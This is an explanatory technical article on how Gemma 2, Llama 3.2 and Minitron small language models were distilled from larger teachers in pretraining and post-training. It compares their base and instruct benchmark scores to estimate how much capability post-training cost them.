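# Telling pretraining distillation apart from alignment distillation in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron small models

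## What are the two kinds of distillation, and what is the capability cost of post-training?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger network, the teacher. Developers of small language models use it at two stages. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, the student can learn from the teacher's predictions. During post-training, when the developer turns the model into an assistant, the student can learn from the teacher's answers or its judgements of answers. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 (the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network), Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and NVIDIA's Minitron models all learned from larger models in pretraining, and at least some of them did so again in post-training.

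Post-training can damage abilities that a model already had, but the small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron models appear to lose little. This may be because larger models taught them to be assistants. Testing that explanation requires exact definitions of the two kinds of distillation and of capability cost.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and it normalises the logits into probabilities for the next token. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the average over all positions of

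$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the observed token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the model's probability.

The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. It continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wants. When OpenAI researchers asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories.

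Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fixed this with a training sequence that many developers have since adapted. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hired labelers wrote good responses to some of the roughly 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers trained the model on those responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers ranked several model-written responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The researchers called the resulting assistants InstructGPT.

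Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

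Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

All of these methods can use human-written responses and human preferences, which is direct alignment. If a larger model supplies the responses, probabilities or preferences instead, the process is alignment distillation. Both produce the instruct model.

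### What distillation changes in the loss

Ordinary pretraining treats the observed token as the only right answer. Distillation replaces that single answer with the teacher's whole probability distribution. The Google DeepMind team, in *Gemma 2* (2024), write the loss for one position as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_{x} q(x)\log p(x),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for each token and $p$ is the student's, both computed from the same preceding text.

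Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", the vocabulary holds only three tokens, and the next word in the document is "cup".

| Next token | Observed text | Teacher ($q$) | Student ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| mug | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| car | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The next-token loss uses one row and equals $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. The distillation loss uses all three and equals $0.6(0.693) + 0.3(1.609) + 0.1(1.204) = 1.019$. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would still have a distillation loss of 0.898, because the teacher spreads its probability over several tokens, so the larger number does not mean that the student is doing worse by the teacher's standard. The excess, 0.121, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Lu and Liu use the KL divergence itself as the loss. Since the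 student cannot change the 0.898, both versions move the parameters in the same direction.

The two kinds of pretraining push the student's logits in different directions. The push on each logit equals the target probability minus the student's probability. Next-token training pushes "cup" up by 0.5, "mug" down by 0.2 and "car" down by 0.3, while distillation pushes "cup" up by 0.1, "mug" up by 0.1 and "car" down by 0.2. Next-token training would eventually correct the student on "mug" too, after enough documents in which someone pours tea into one. The teacher's probabilities provide this correction immediately, so the Gemma team describes distillation as a way to simulate training on more text than they had.

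Developers can also combine the two targets. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the paper by Hinton and colleagues from which these methods descend, recommends a weighted average of a loss on the teacher's probabilities and a loss on the correct answers, because a small model usually cannot match its teacher exactly and it helps if its errors are towards the correct answer. In Lu and Liu's notation, the mixture is $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the KL loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tea example gives $0.5(0.693) + 0.5(0.121) = 0.407$.

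### Three forms of distillation

The word covers three procedures, which differ in who writes the text and in what the teacher provides.

| Form | Who writes the text | What the teacher provides | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching logits on existing text | People, mostly; the text is ordinary pretraining data | A probability for every possible next token | Pretraining |
| Imitating teacher-written responses | The teacher | The response itself | Post-training |
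| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the tokens that the student wrote | Post-training |

"Pretraining distillation" here means training the student to match the teacher's logits on pretraining text, as in the tea example. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and in its simplest version the two models must share a vocabulary.

Imitating a teacher's responses requires much less access to the teacher, and a developer can do it with a commercial model that returns only text. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) call this distilled supervised fine-tuning in *Zephyr*. The developer prompts the teacher, collects its responses and trains the student on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The target is again a single observed token, so the teacher influences the student only through the words it chose. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the team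 used about 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then used another teacher, GPT-4, in place of human labelers. It rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, and the team used DPO to train the student to favour the higher-rated response in each pair.

In on-policy distillation the student writes a response, and the teacher assigns probabilities to its tokens. The rationale is that an assistant in use continues its own text, slips included, whereas a student trained only on teacher-written responses has no practice at recovering from its own errors. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard loss as the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability where the pretraining version weights it by the teacher's:

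$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For the tea example, the reverse KL is 0.157. The token "car" contributes 0.330, and the other two tokens reduce the total. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a student for putting probability where its teacher puts little. The implementation that needs the least compute scores only the token the student picked, so a student that wrote "car" would receive a penalty of $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ at that position.

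A test in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) shows that gains from distillation don't always come from a larger teacher. The teacher and student were both FLAN T5-Large, but the teacher had extra training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and solved 20.5% of them against the student's 14.4%. Students that learned from this teacher outperformed it, and the on-policy versions did best.

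The Gemma team used all three forms on their smaller models, one in pretraining and two in post-training. This match between form and stage is a convention, not a mathematical requirement. Gao and colleagues, for instance, match a teacher's full probabilities during preference training, on both the preferred and the rejected responses. Alignment distillation is defined by its purpose, which is to teach a base model to behave as an assistant, regardless of the loss used.

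### The capability cost

The post-training capability cost is the base model's score minus the instruct model's score on the same capability test. If a base model scores 60 and its instruct version scores 57, the cost is 3 points. If the instruct version scores 62, the cost is −2 points, which is a gain. Researchers often call this the alignment tax, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it the same way. Other authors subtract in the opposite order and report losses as negative numbers, so the sign needs checking in each paper.

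*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Two larger studies followed in 2022. Only one of them supports the common summary of both, which is that alignment reduces the performance of small models but either maintains or improves that of large ones.

Ouyang and colleagues post-trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their appendix lists scores for two versions of RLHF, plain PPO and PPO-ptx, the second of which keeps mixing in some pretraining text to protect old abilities. The drops below are the base models' scores minus the RLHF models' scores, in points, when the prompt contains no worked examples ("zero-shot").

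| Test | Method | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | PPO | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| | PPO-ptx | −0.3 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | PPO | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| | PPO-ptx | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | PPO | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| | PPO-ptx | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| RTE (does a passage support a claim?) | PPO | 4.7 | −9.1 | −14.1 |
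| | PPO-ptx | −1.1 | −4.0 | −10.5 |

Only RTE fits the common summary. On SQuADv2 and DROP, the largest model lost the most under plain PPO, and on HellaSwag size made little difference. The results also depend heavily on the form of the test. On SQuADv2, the 6-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model scores 11.4 points below its base zero-shot, but about 1.5 points above it when the prompt includes four worked passages ("few-shot"). The model's parameters are identical in both tests, so most of the zero-shot loss came from how it responded to a prompt without examples, and little of it can be lost reading ability.

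*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the capability cost of RLHF depends on model size. The team, at Anthropic, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Smaller models showed "severe 'alignment taxes'", while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved zero-shot and held steady few-shot. When the team applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, small models also got worse at writing functions and large ones got better. The researchers suggested that this may be because larger models fine-tune more effectively and forget less of what they knew, as earlier work had found.

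The two studies' results differ even on HellaSwag, where Bai and colleagues' large models improved but the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost 3.8 points after plain PPO. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written responses before RLHF, a step that Bai and colleagues did not use and that alone accounts for 2.8 of the 3.8 points. Model size is therefore one of several influences on capability loss, and the training recipe can outweigh it.

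Bai and colleagues also noted that they had collected their human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data resembled the large models' own writing and may have suited the small ones less. Part of the small models' tax could come from that mismatch. Similarly, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT learned from a reward model of 6 billion parameters. People supplied the preferences in both projects, but the smallest models' training also depended on larger models, so it is not a perfectly clean case of direct alignment.

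Later work on small models points the same way as Bai and colleagues but does not settle the matter. Gao and colleagues report that DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench rating by 0.34 and a 1.8-billion-parameter model's by 0.07, but lowered a 500-million-parameter model's by 0.02. MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10, measures how good an assistant DPO produced, not how much knowledge or reasoning ability the model lost. The three models also come from more than one family, so size was not the only difference between them.

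An average can also hide large losses on individual tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), eight repeated runs of a DPO variant lowered performance by 30.16 points on a routing task, by 3.52 on producing structured data in JSON, and by 0.55 on an extraction task, which was too small a change to detect. A test suite without the routing task would have made the model look almost unharmed. Gaps in the preference data did not predict the losses. Extraction had no direct coverage and showed no detectable loss, while the JSON task had 171 training pairs and still declined.

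Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the two Llama 3.2 models all have fewer than the 13 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues saw capability losses from post-training turn into gains. That evidence suggests post-training should noticeably reduce these models' capabilities. If the loss is small, a teacher in post-training may have made the change gentler, a teacher in pretraining may have left a base model that is harder to damage, or the usual benchmarks may miss the damage. If a developer distilled the same model at both stages, it is unclear which stage explains the small loss.

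## How were Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron trained?

All three developers document pretraining distillation fairly well but leave larger gaps in their accounts of post-training. Google DeepMind states that a larger model generated most of the responses it used to fine-tune Gemma 2. NVIDIA fine-tuned one Minitron model on data from a collection that was over 98% model-generated, but does not say where the fine-tuning data for its later Minitron models came from. Meta has not disclosed how much of the post-training data for its small Llama 3.2 models came from larger models.

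Meta and NVIDIA made their small models by pruning, which removes layers or units from a trained larger model. These students therefore started with weights from the larger model and also learned from a teacher. The Gemma team reports no pruning.

### Gemma 2

The Gemma team trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, mostly English text from web documents, code and science articles. The distillation loss in *Gemma 2* has no added next-token term. The largest model in the family, the 27B, had no teacher in pretraining and learned by next-token prediction from 13 trillion tokens.

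These are very long training runs for such small models. For a fixed amount of computation, there is a compute-optimal balance between a model's size and the number of tokens it trains on, and the team says it trained its two distilled models on more than 50 times the optimal number. That multiple is approximate, since the team elsewhere describes 500 billion tokens as ten times the optimum for a 2B model, which would make 2 trillion tokens about 40 times.

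The team does not name the pretraining teacher. The best clue is a smaller experiment in which they distilled a 2B model from a 7B model, choosing those sizes to keep a ratio similar to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". Gemma 2 9B's teacher therefore probably had 27 billion parameters and may have been Gemma 2 27B. There is no similar clue about Gemma 2 2B's teacher. A Gemini teacher would also have been technically convenient, because Gemma 2 uses the same tokenizer as Google's larger Gemini models.

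It is also unknown whether the teacher was a base model or an instruct model. A student trained on an instruct model's probabilities could learn some assistant behaviour before post-training begins, which would make the two kinds of distillation harder to tell apart.

Gemma 2's post-training started with supervised fine-tuning on real and synthetic prompts. Some of the real ones came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, from which the team used only the users' prompts. A larger teacher wrote most of the responses and also supplied probabilities for on-policy distillation, which makes Gemma 2 a definite case of alignment distillation. The size of the teacher's contribution is less certain, because *Gemma 2* describes the responses as "predominantly" synthetic without giving a percentage, and the mix also included human-written examples.

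The team then applied RLHF, using a reward model an order of magnitude larger than the model being trained. That implies roughly 20 billion parameters for the 2B model's reward model and 90 billion for the 9B's. The team trained the reward model on labelled English preference data but does not state whether people or models labelled it. If people did, the student still learned their preferences through the scores of a much larger model, as the smallest InstructGPT did.

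Two other parts of the recipe involve no teacher but could affect how much capability survives. The team averaged the weights of models from different training phases and from runs with different settings. It also added examples that encourage the model to hedge, refuse, and base its answers on the text in the prompt. These examples improved factuality scores, and the team reports that they did not lower other metrics. So the team was checking for capability loss while it adjusted the data, and could have rejected a mixture that caused too much.

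The Gemma 2 team describes a single post-training recipe for the whole family. If the 27B model followed it, its post-training teacher had more than 27 billion parameters and must have come from outside the Gemma 2 family. The 27B model would then have had alignment distillation but no pretraining distillation. Of all the models in the three families, it would come closest to isolating one kind of distillation, although it is also three times the size of the 9B model and was trained on more text.

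### How Meta built the small Llama 3.2 models

Meta made the Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), describes structured pruning "in a single shot manner", meaning that Meta removed whole parts of the network at once and adjusted what remained. Meta then used distillation to recover the performance lost in pruning, training the smaller models with logits from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as targets for each token.

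In the announcement, Meta does not say which parts it removed or how it combined the two teachers' logits. It also does not say whether the loss kept an ordinary next-token term, or whether the teachers were base or instruct models.

Meta reports in the Llama 3.2 model card, reposted by NousResearch, that the pretraining budget was up to 9 trillion tokens. It also reports that training took 370,000 GPU hours for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B, and that generating logits took another 86,000. These figures allow a rough check on how much of the text the larger teacher model could have processed.

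A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, so the 70B teacher needs about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$. The H100 chips that Meta used can perform at most $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed,

$$\frac{86{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}}{1.4 \times 10^{11}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{12},$$

or 2.2 trillion tokens. Real workloads run well below the peak. NVIDIA, in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), gives 41% for most of its own training on these chips, and at that rate the 70B teacher would have covered about 0.9 trillion tokens.

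Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would at most double these estimates. They would be too low if Meta counted some of the teachers' work as training time. If it did not, most of the 9 trillion tokens came without the 70B model's logits, and on those tokens the students learned from the 8B teacher or from ordinary next-token prediction. "Distilled from 8B and 70B" is accurate but may describe only part of pretraining.

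### Where Llama 3.2's post-training data came from

Meta used a recipe similar to Llama 3.1's, with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, a model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best one as a training example. Meta also mentions synthetic data and careful filtering, and lists skills it wanted to balance, such as summarization, rewriting and tool use. It does not name the model that generated the synthetic data or say what share of the total data was synthetic.

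According to NousResearch's copy of the model card, Meta's safety training combined human-generated data from its vendors with synthetic data, but the card again gives no proportions. The copy NVIDIA hosts lists both the data collection method and the labelling method as unknown.

The recipe for Llama 3.1 is much better documented. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators compared two responses from different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited it to improve it further. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons. The best available chat model then generated 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data also included synthetic data for particular skills and small amounts of human-curated data.

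People therefore supplied the preferences for Llama 3.1, while models wrote most of the training responses. Code alone accounted for more than 2.7 million synthetic examples. The researchers give a full breakdown only for the multilingual data:

| Source of multilingual fine-tuning data | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing datasets for other language tasks | 44.2% |
| Translated reasoning data | 34.6% |
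| Rejection-sampled responses | 18.8% |
| Human annotations | 2.4% |

Training on model-written data is alignment distillation only when the model that wrote it is larger than the student. Most of the procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the 405-billion-parameter flagship, which had no larger Llama to learn from. Its training data came largely from its own earlier versions and from specialist models. The researchers found that training it on its own synthetic code did not help and could make it worse, so they had to run and test the code to give the model something reliable to learn from. The 8B and 70B models, however, improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. The researchers also state that they used the flagship to improve the smaller models in post-training, so alignment distillation is documented for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

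It is reasonable to expect the same for Llama 3.2, but Meta does not specify which model wrote the candidates for rejection sampling in its "similar recipe". If the 1B model wrote them, it learned from its own best responses, and a larger model contributed only if the reward model was larger. If Llama 3.1 70B or 405B wrote them, the 1B model learned from a teacher, as Zephyr did.

*Llama Herd Expands*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, states that Meta fine-tuned the 1B and 3B models on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. This is plausible, but Meta does not say so in its announcement. It names Llama 3.1 as a source of synthetic data only for the larger Llama 3.2 models, which process images.

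The preference data raises a similar problem. For Llama 3.1, the researchers mainly used the newest comparisons for DPO, because the responses being compared came from the best recent models and resembled what the model in training would write. If Meta reused these comparisons for the 1B model, it trained a very small model on preferences about much larger models' writing. Bai and colleagues suspected that such a mismatch had hurt their small models. New comparisons of small models' responses would have avoided the mismatch, but Meta does not report collecting any.

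The Llama 3.1 recipe also includes several steps that could keep capability scores high without a teacher model. The researchers added a next-token term to the DPO loss to keep the model from becoming less likely to produce the preferred response. They averaged models from different runs, and in each round they adjusted the data to improve results on many benchmarks. About 8% of the fine-tuning examples were exam-like questions, which could directly help a model on multiple-choice tests. If Llama 3.2 was trained the same way, its post-training included practice for the kind of test that researchers use to measure capability loss.

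### Minitron

NVIDIA has published two versions of the Minitron method. In the first, described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) compressed NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B into models with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

To make the Minitron models, researchers first ran 1,024 text samples through the large model and measured the activity of its components. These were the attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, the neurons in the layers between them, and the channels, which are the individual numbers that represent each token inside the network. The researchers then cut the least active components out of the weight matrices. There are many ways to reach a given size, so they listed 15 designs for the 8B model and 18 for the 4B, retrained each one briefly on about 1.8 billion tokens, and chose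 the best for each size.

They then retrained the chosen model on 94 billion tokens with the KL divergence from teacher to student as the only loss. They got the best results without the next-token loss. They pruned the 4B model from the 8B model, because removing almost three-quarters of the original weights at once did more damage than pruning in two steps. For the 4B model's final retraining, they still used the original 15B model as the teacher, which worked better than using the 8B model.

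The 94 billion tokens are about 1% of the 8 trillion that Nemotron-4 15B was trained on. Most of the training behind a Minitron model was therefore done on its parent, and distillation repaired the damage caused by pruning. As far as its developers report, Gemma 2 2B was trained with a teacher throughout. Pretraining distillation could easily affect later post-training differently in these two cases.

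The retraining text may also have contained some assistant-style examples. Muralidharan and colleagues drew on the "continued training" data that NVIDIA had used at the end of Nemotron-4's pretraining. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, that last phase for the 340B model included a small number of question-and-answer alignment examples, to help the model answer such questions in evaluations. NVIDIA also states that the 340B and 15B models shared a data blend. NVIDIA does not confirm that the Minitron models saw these examples, but if they did, they had a little alignment training, with the teacher's probabilities as the target, before anyone measured their base scores.

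#### Teacher correction

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the method to models from other companies. They compressed Mistral NeMo 12B into an 8B model, MN-Minitron, and Llama 3.1 8B into two 4B models. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B were also derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

NVIDIA did not have the text that Mistral AI and Meta had used for pretraining, and the original models were poor teachers on NVIDIA's own data. The researchers suspected that the two bodies of text contained tokens in different proportions. They therefore fine-tuned the teacher on NVIDIA's data for about 100 billion tokens at a low learning rate before using its probabilities, a step called teacher correction. This reduced the loss on held-out text by more than 6%. Correcting the teacher while the student was learning from it worked about as well.

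Correcting the teacher used more tokens than distilling the 4B models, which took 94 billion. Distilling MN-Minitron 8B took 380 billion. The researchers found that the correction raised some of the teacher's benchmark scores and lowered others. They think their dataset probably explains why MN-Minitron outperformed its parent on two tests. Differences between a Minitron model and its parent therefore partly reflect the text they were trained on.

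The two 4B models differ in how the researchers pruned them. They made the "width" version by keeping all 32 layers and narrowing each one. They made the "depth" version by removing 16 consecutive layers, chosen by testing the shortened model on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. They treated the two versions mostly alike otherwise, with the same parent model, number of distillation tokens and alignment recipe, so a large difference in capability losses would suggest that pruning was the cause.

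#### Alignment

The researchers used different methods for the two generations of Minitron. Muralidharan and colleagues aligned Minitron 4B using only supervised fine-tuning on the instruction data from Nemotron-4 340B, and report no preference training. They do not report an instruct version of the 8B model.

Minitron 4B's instruction data appears to come from the pipeline NVIDIA used to align its 340B model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, that pipeline generated over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. NVIDIA's researchers used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples: 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and 10,000 for the reward model and preference training. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a much larger model than Minitron 4B, wrote many of the prompts, and unfinished versions of NVIDIA's own assistant wrote some of the dialogue.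 This makes Minitron 4B a strong case of alignment distillation, although the synthetic share of the data it learned from may differ from 98%.

For the later models, Sreenivas and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, first on mathematics and code and then on general instructions, followed by two rounds of reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). RPO resembles DPO but also accounts for how much higher a reward model scores the preferred response. Sreenivas and colleagues do not state where the responses or the preferences came from. NVIDIA had used RPO for Nemotron-4 340B, so the researchers may have reused that model's synthetic data and reward model.

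The extra mathematics and code training makes capability loss harder to measure. If an instruct model solves more mathematics problems than its base model, the gain could come from mathematics practice in post-training and could hide losses elsewhere.

### Documented and undisclosed facts

The token counts below cover the small model's own pretraining or retraining. They leave out the text that its parent had already learned from.

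| | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Minitron 4B and 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B and MN-Minitron 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight inheritance | None reported | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron-4 15B; the 4B came through the 8B | Llama 3.1 8B for the 4B models; Mistral NeMo 12B for the 8B |
| Pretraining teacher | Unnamed; probably a 27B model for the 9B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Nemotron-4 15B | The parent model, after teacher correction |
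| Tokens | 2 trillion; 8 trillion | Up to 9 trillion | 94 billion each | 94 billion; 380 billion |
| Source of responses | Mostly a larger, unnamed model | Not disclosed; mostly models in the Llama 3.1 recipe | For the 4B, Nemotron-4 340B's instruction data, mostly synthetic | Not disclosed |
| Source of preferences | Labelled data from an unstated source, through a larger reward model | Not disclosed; people in the Llama 3.1 recipe | No preference training reported | Not disclosed |
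| Other undisclosed facts | Whether the pretraining teacher was a base or instruct model; the share of teacher-written responses | How much text had teacher logits; which model wrote the synthetic data; the size of the reward model | Whether the retraining text included alignment examples | Whether the alignment data matches Nemotron-4 340B's; which reward model RPO used |

### Later small models

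Developers have continued to distil at both stages. For Gemma 3 (2025), Google DeepMind used a teacher in pretraining for every size, including the 27B, and a large instruct model as the teacher in post-training. Mistral AI built Ministral 3 (2026) by pruning and distilling a larger model, and used a teacher again in supervised fine-tuning. For MobileLLM-Pro (2025, about 1 billion parameters), Meta used logits from Llama 4 Scout in pretraining. Its post-training counts as alignment distillation only if a larger model also supplied the instruction data or preferences.

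## How much capability did these models lose in post-training?

In most published comparisons, the small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron models scored higher after post-training. But the developers compared the base and instruct versions on only a few tests, mostly of exam knowledge, mathematics and code, and post-training often includes practice in those skills. Llama 3.2 1B is the only one of these models that independent teams tested more widely in both versions, and it lost 3 to 5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. For other abilities, such as recalling a fact without a list of options, the developers published scores only for the base versions.

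### The developers' own scores

Google reports scores for the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 on two tests, MMLU and MBPP. MMLU has four-option exam questions on academic and professional subjects. MBPP has short Python problems, with tests that check whether the model's code works. Each cell below gives the base score, the instruct score and the change in points.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
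|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 → 56.1 (+3.9) | 71.3 → 72.3 (+1.0) | 75.2 → 76.2 (+1.0) |
| MBPP | 30.2 → 36.6 (+6.4) | 52.4 → 59.2 (+6.8) | 62.6 → 67.4 (+4.8) |

All six scores rose in post-training. The 27B, which had no pretraining teacher, gained about as much on MMLU as the 9B, although the two models differ in other ways too. *Gemma 2* gives base scores on 17 tests, so the two tests compared here are a small sample.

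NVIDIA's hosted copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 model card lists seven tests for the base models. Only two of them, MMLU and ARC-Challenge (a set of difficult school science questions), are also listed for the instruct models.

| Test | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.2 → 49.3 (+17.1) | 58.0 → 63.4 (+5.4) | 5 for both versions |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.8 → 59.4 (+26.6) | 69.1 → 78.6 (+9.5) | 25 for base, none for instruct |

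These gains are much larger than Gemma 2's, but Meta tested the base and instruct models differently. It used a different number of examples for each on ARC-Challenge, and the card lists the metric as "acc_char" for the base models and "acc" for the instruct models without defining either. The name "acc_char" suggests that Meta scored the base models on which answer letter they chose.

The card also reports a long-document retrieval score for each version, but the scores come from different tests. The 1B base model scores 96.8 on finding a single planted item, and the instruct model scores 75.0 on finding several, so the 21.8-point difference doesn't measure a loss from post-training.

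Sreenivas and colleagues report more overlap for the Minitron models. HumanEval, like MBPP, is a test of writing Python functions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 58.6 → 59.3 | 24.1 → 65.1 | 28.2 → 57.4 | 23.3 → 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth | 58.7 → 61.2 | 16.8 → 71.1 | 30.7 → 60.3 | No base score |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width | 60.5 → 59.9 | 41.2 → 79.8 | 32.4 → 65.1 | No base score |
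| MN-Minitron 8B | 69.5 → 70.4 | 58.5 → 87.1 | 43.8 → 72.5 | 36.2 → 71.3 |

Only MMLU appears to have been run the same way for both versions, with five worked examples. On GSM8K, the base models were given five examples and the instruct models none. Neither version was given examples on the two coding tests, but the researchers sampled the base models' answers with some randomness and averaged the results, while the instruct models always output the most probable next token.

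MMLU barely moved, while mathematics and code scores rose by 16 to 54 points. This fits a recipe that began with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code. On GSM8K, the depth-pruned base model was 24 points behind the width-pruned one, but its instruct version was only 9 behind, which shows that a base score can be a poor guide to what a model can do after a little training.

The width-pruned model's 0.6-point drop on MMLU is the only loss in the table, and it is too small to mean much. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.41 points for an MMLU score near 50%, due to the limited number of questions. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.6 points, roughly the size of the drop. The depth-pruned model gained 2.5 points, so the two models' changes differ by about 3 points. With one training run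 of each, this is weak evidence that the pruning method affects how much capability a model loses in post-training.

### Independent tests of Llama 3.2 1B

Two teams outside Meta tested the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) used lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source testing program. *SmolLM2* (2025), which presents a family of small models from Hugging Face, included Llama 3.2 1B as a competitor and used the testing program lighteval.

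| Test | Srivastava and colleagues | *SmolLM2* |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 63.8 → 60.8 (−3.0) | 61.2 → 56.1 (−5.1) |
| ARC (school science) | Easy: 60.6 → 63.3 (+2.7); Challenge: 36.0 → 38.0 (+2.0) | 49.2 → 41.6 (−7.6) |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | Not tested | 74.8 → 72.3 (−2.5) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 36.8 → 34.8 (−2.0) | Base only |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.9 → 55.4 (+8.5) | Base only |
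| MathQA | 29.2 → 32.9 (+3.7) | Not tested |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU, up to ten options) | Not tested | 11.7 → 12.7 (+1.0) |
| GSM8K | 6.4 → 33.4 (+27.0) | 7.6 → 37.4 (+29.8) |
| MATH (competition problems) | – | 3.3 → 19.5 (+16.2) |
| HumanEval | Not tested | 18.9 → 33.5 (+14.6) |

Both teams found a loss on HellaSwag. The loss Srivastava and colleagues measured is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The drop on OpenBookQA is smaller than its standard error, which is about 3 points because the test has few questions.

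The teams disagree about whether the model got better or worse on ARC after post-training. Their base scores are close. Srivastava and colleagues' Easy and Challenge results average 48.3, against 49.2 in *SmolLM2*. But their instruct scores are 9 points apart. The teams could have gotten different results because they prompted the instruct model differently, for example if only one team put the questions in the chat format the model learned in post-training.

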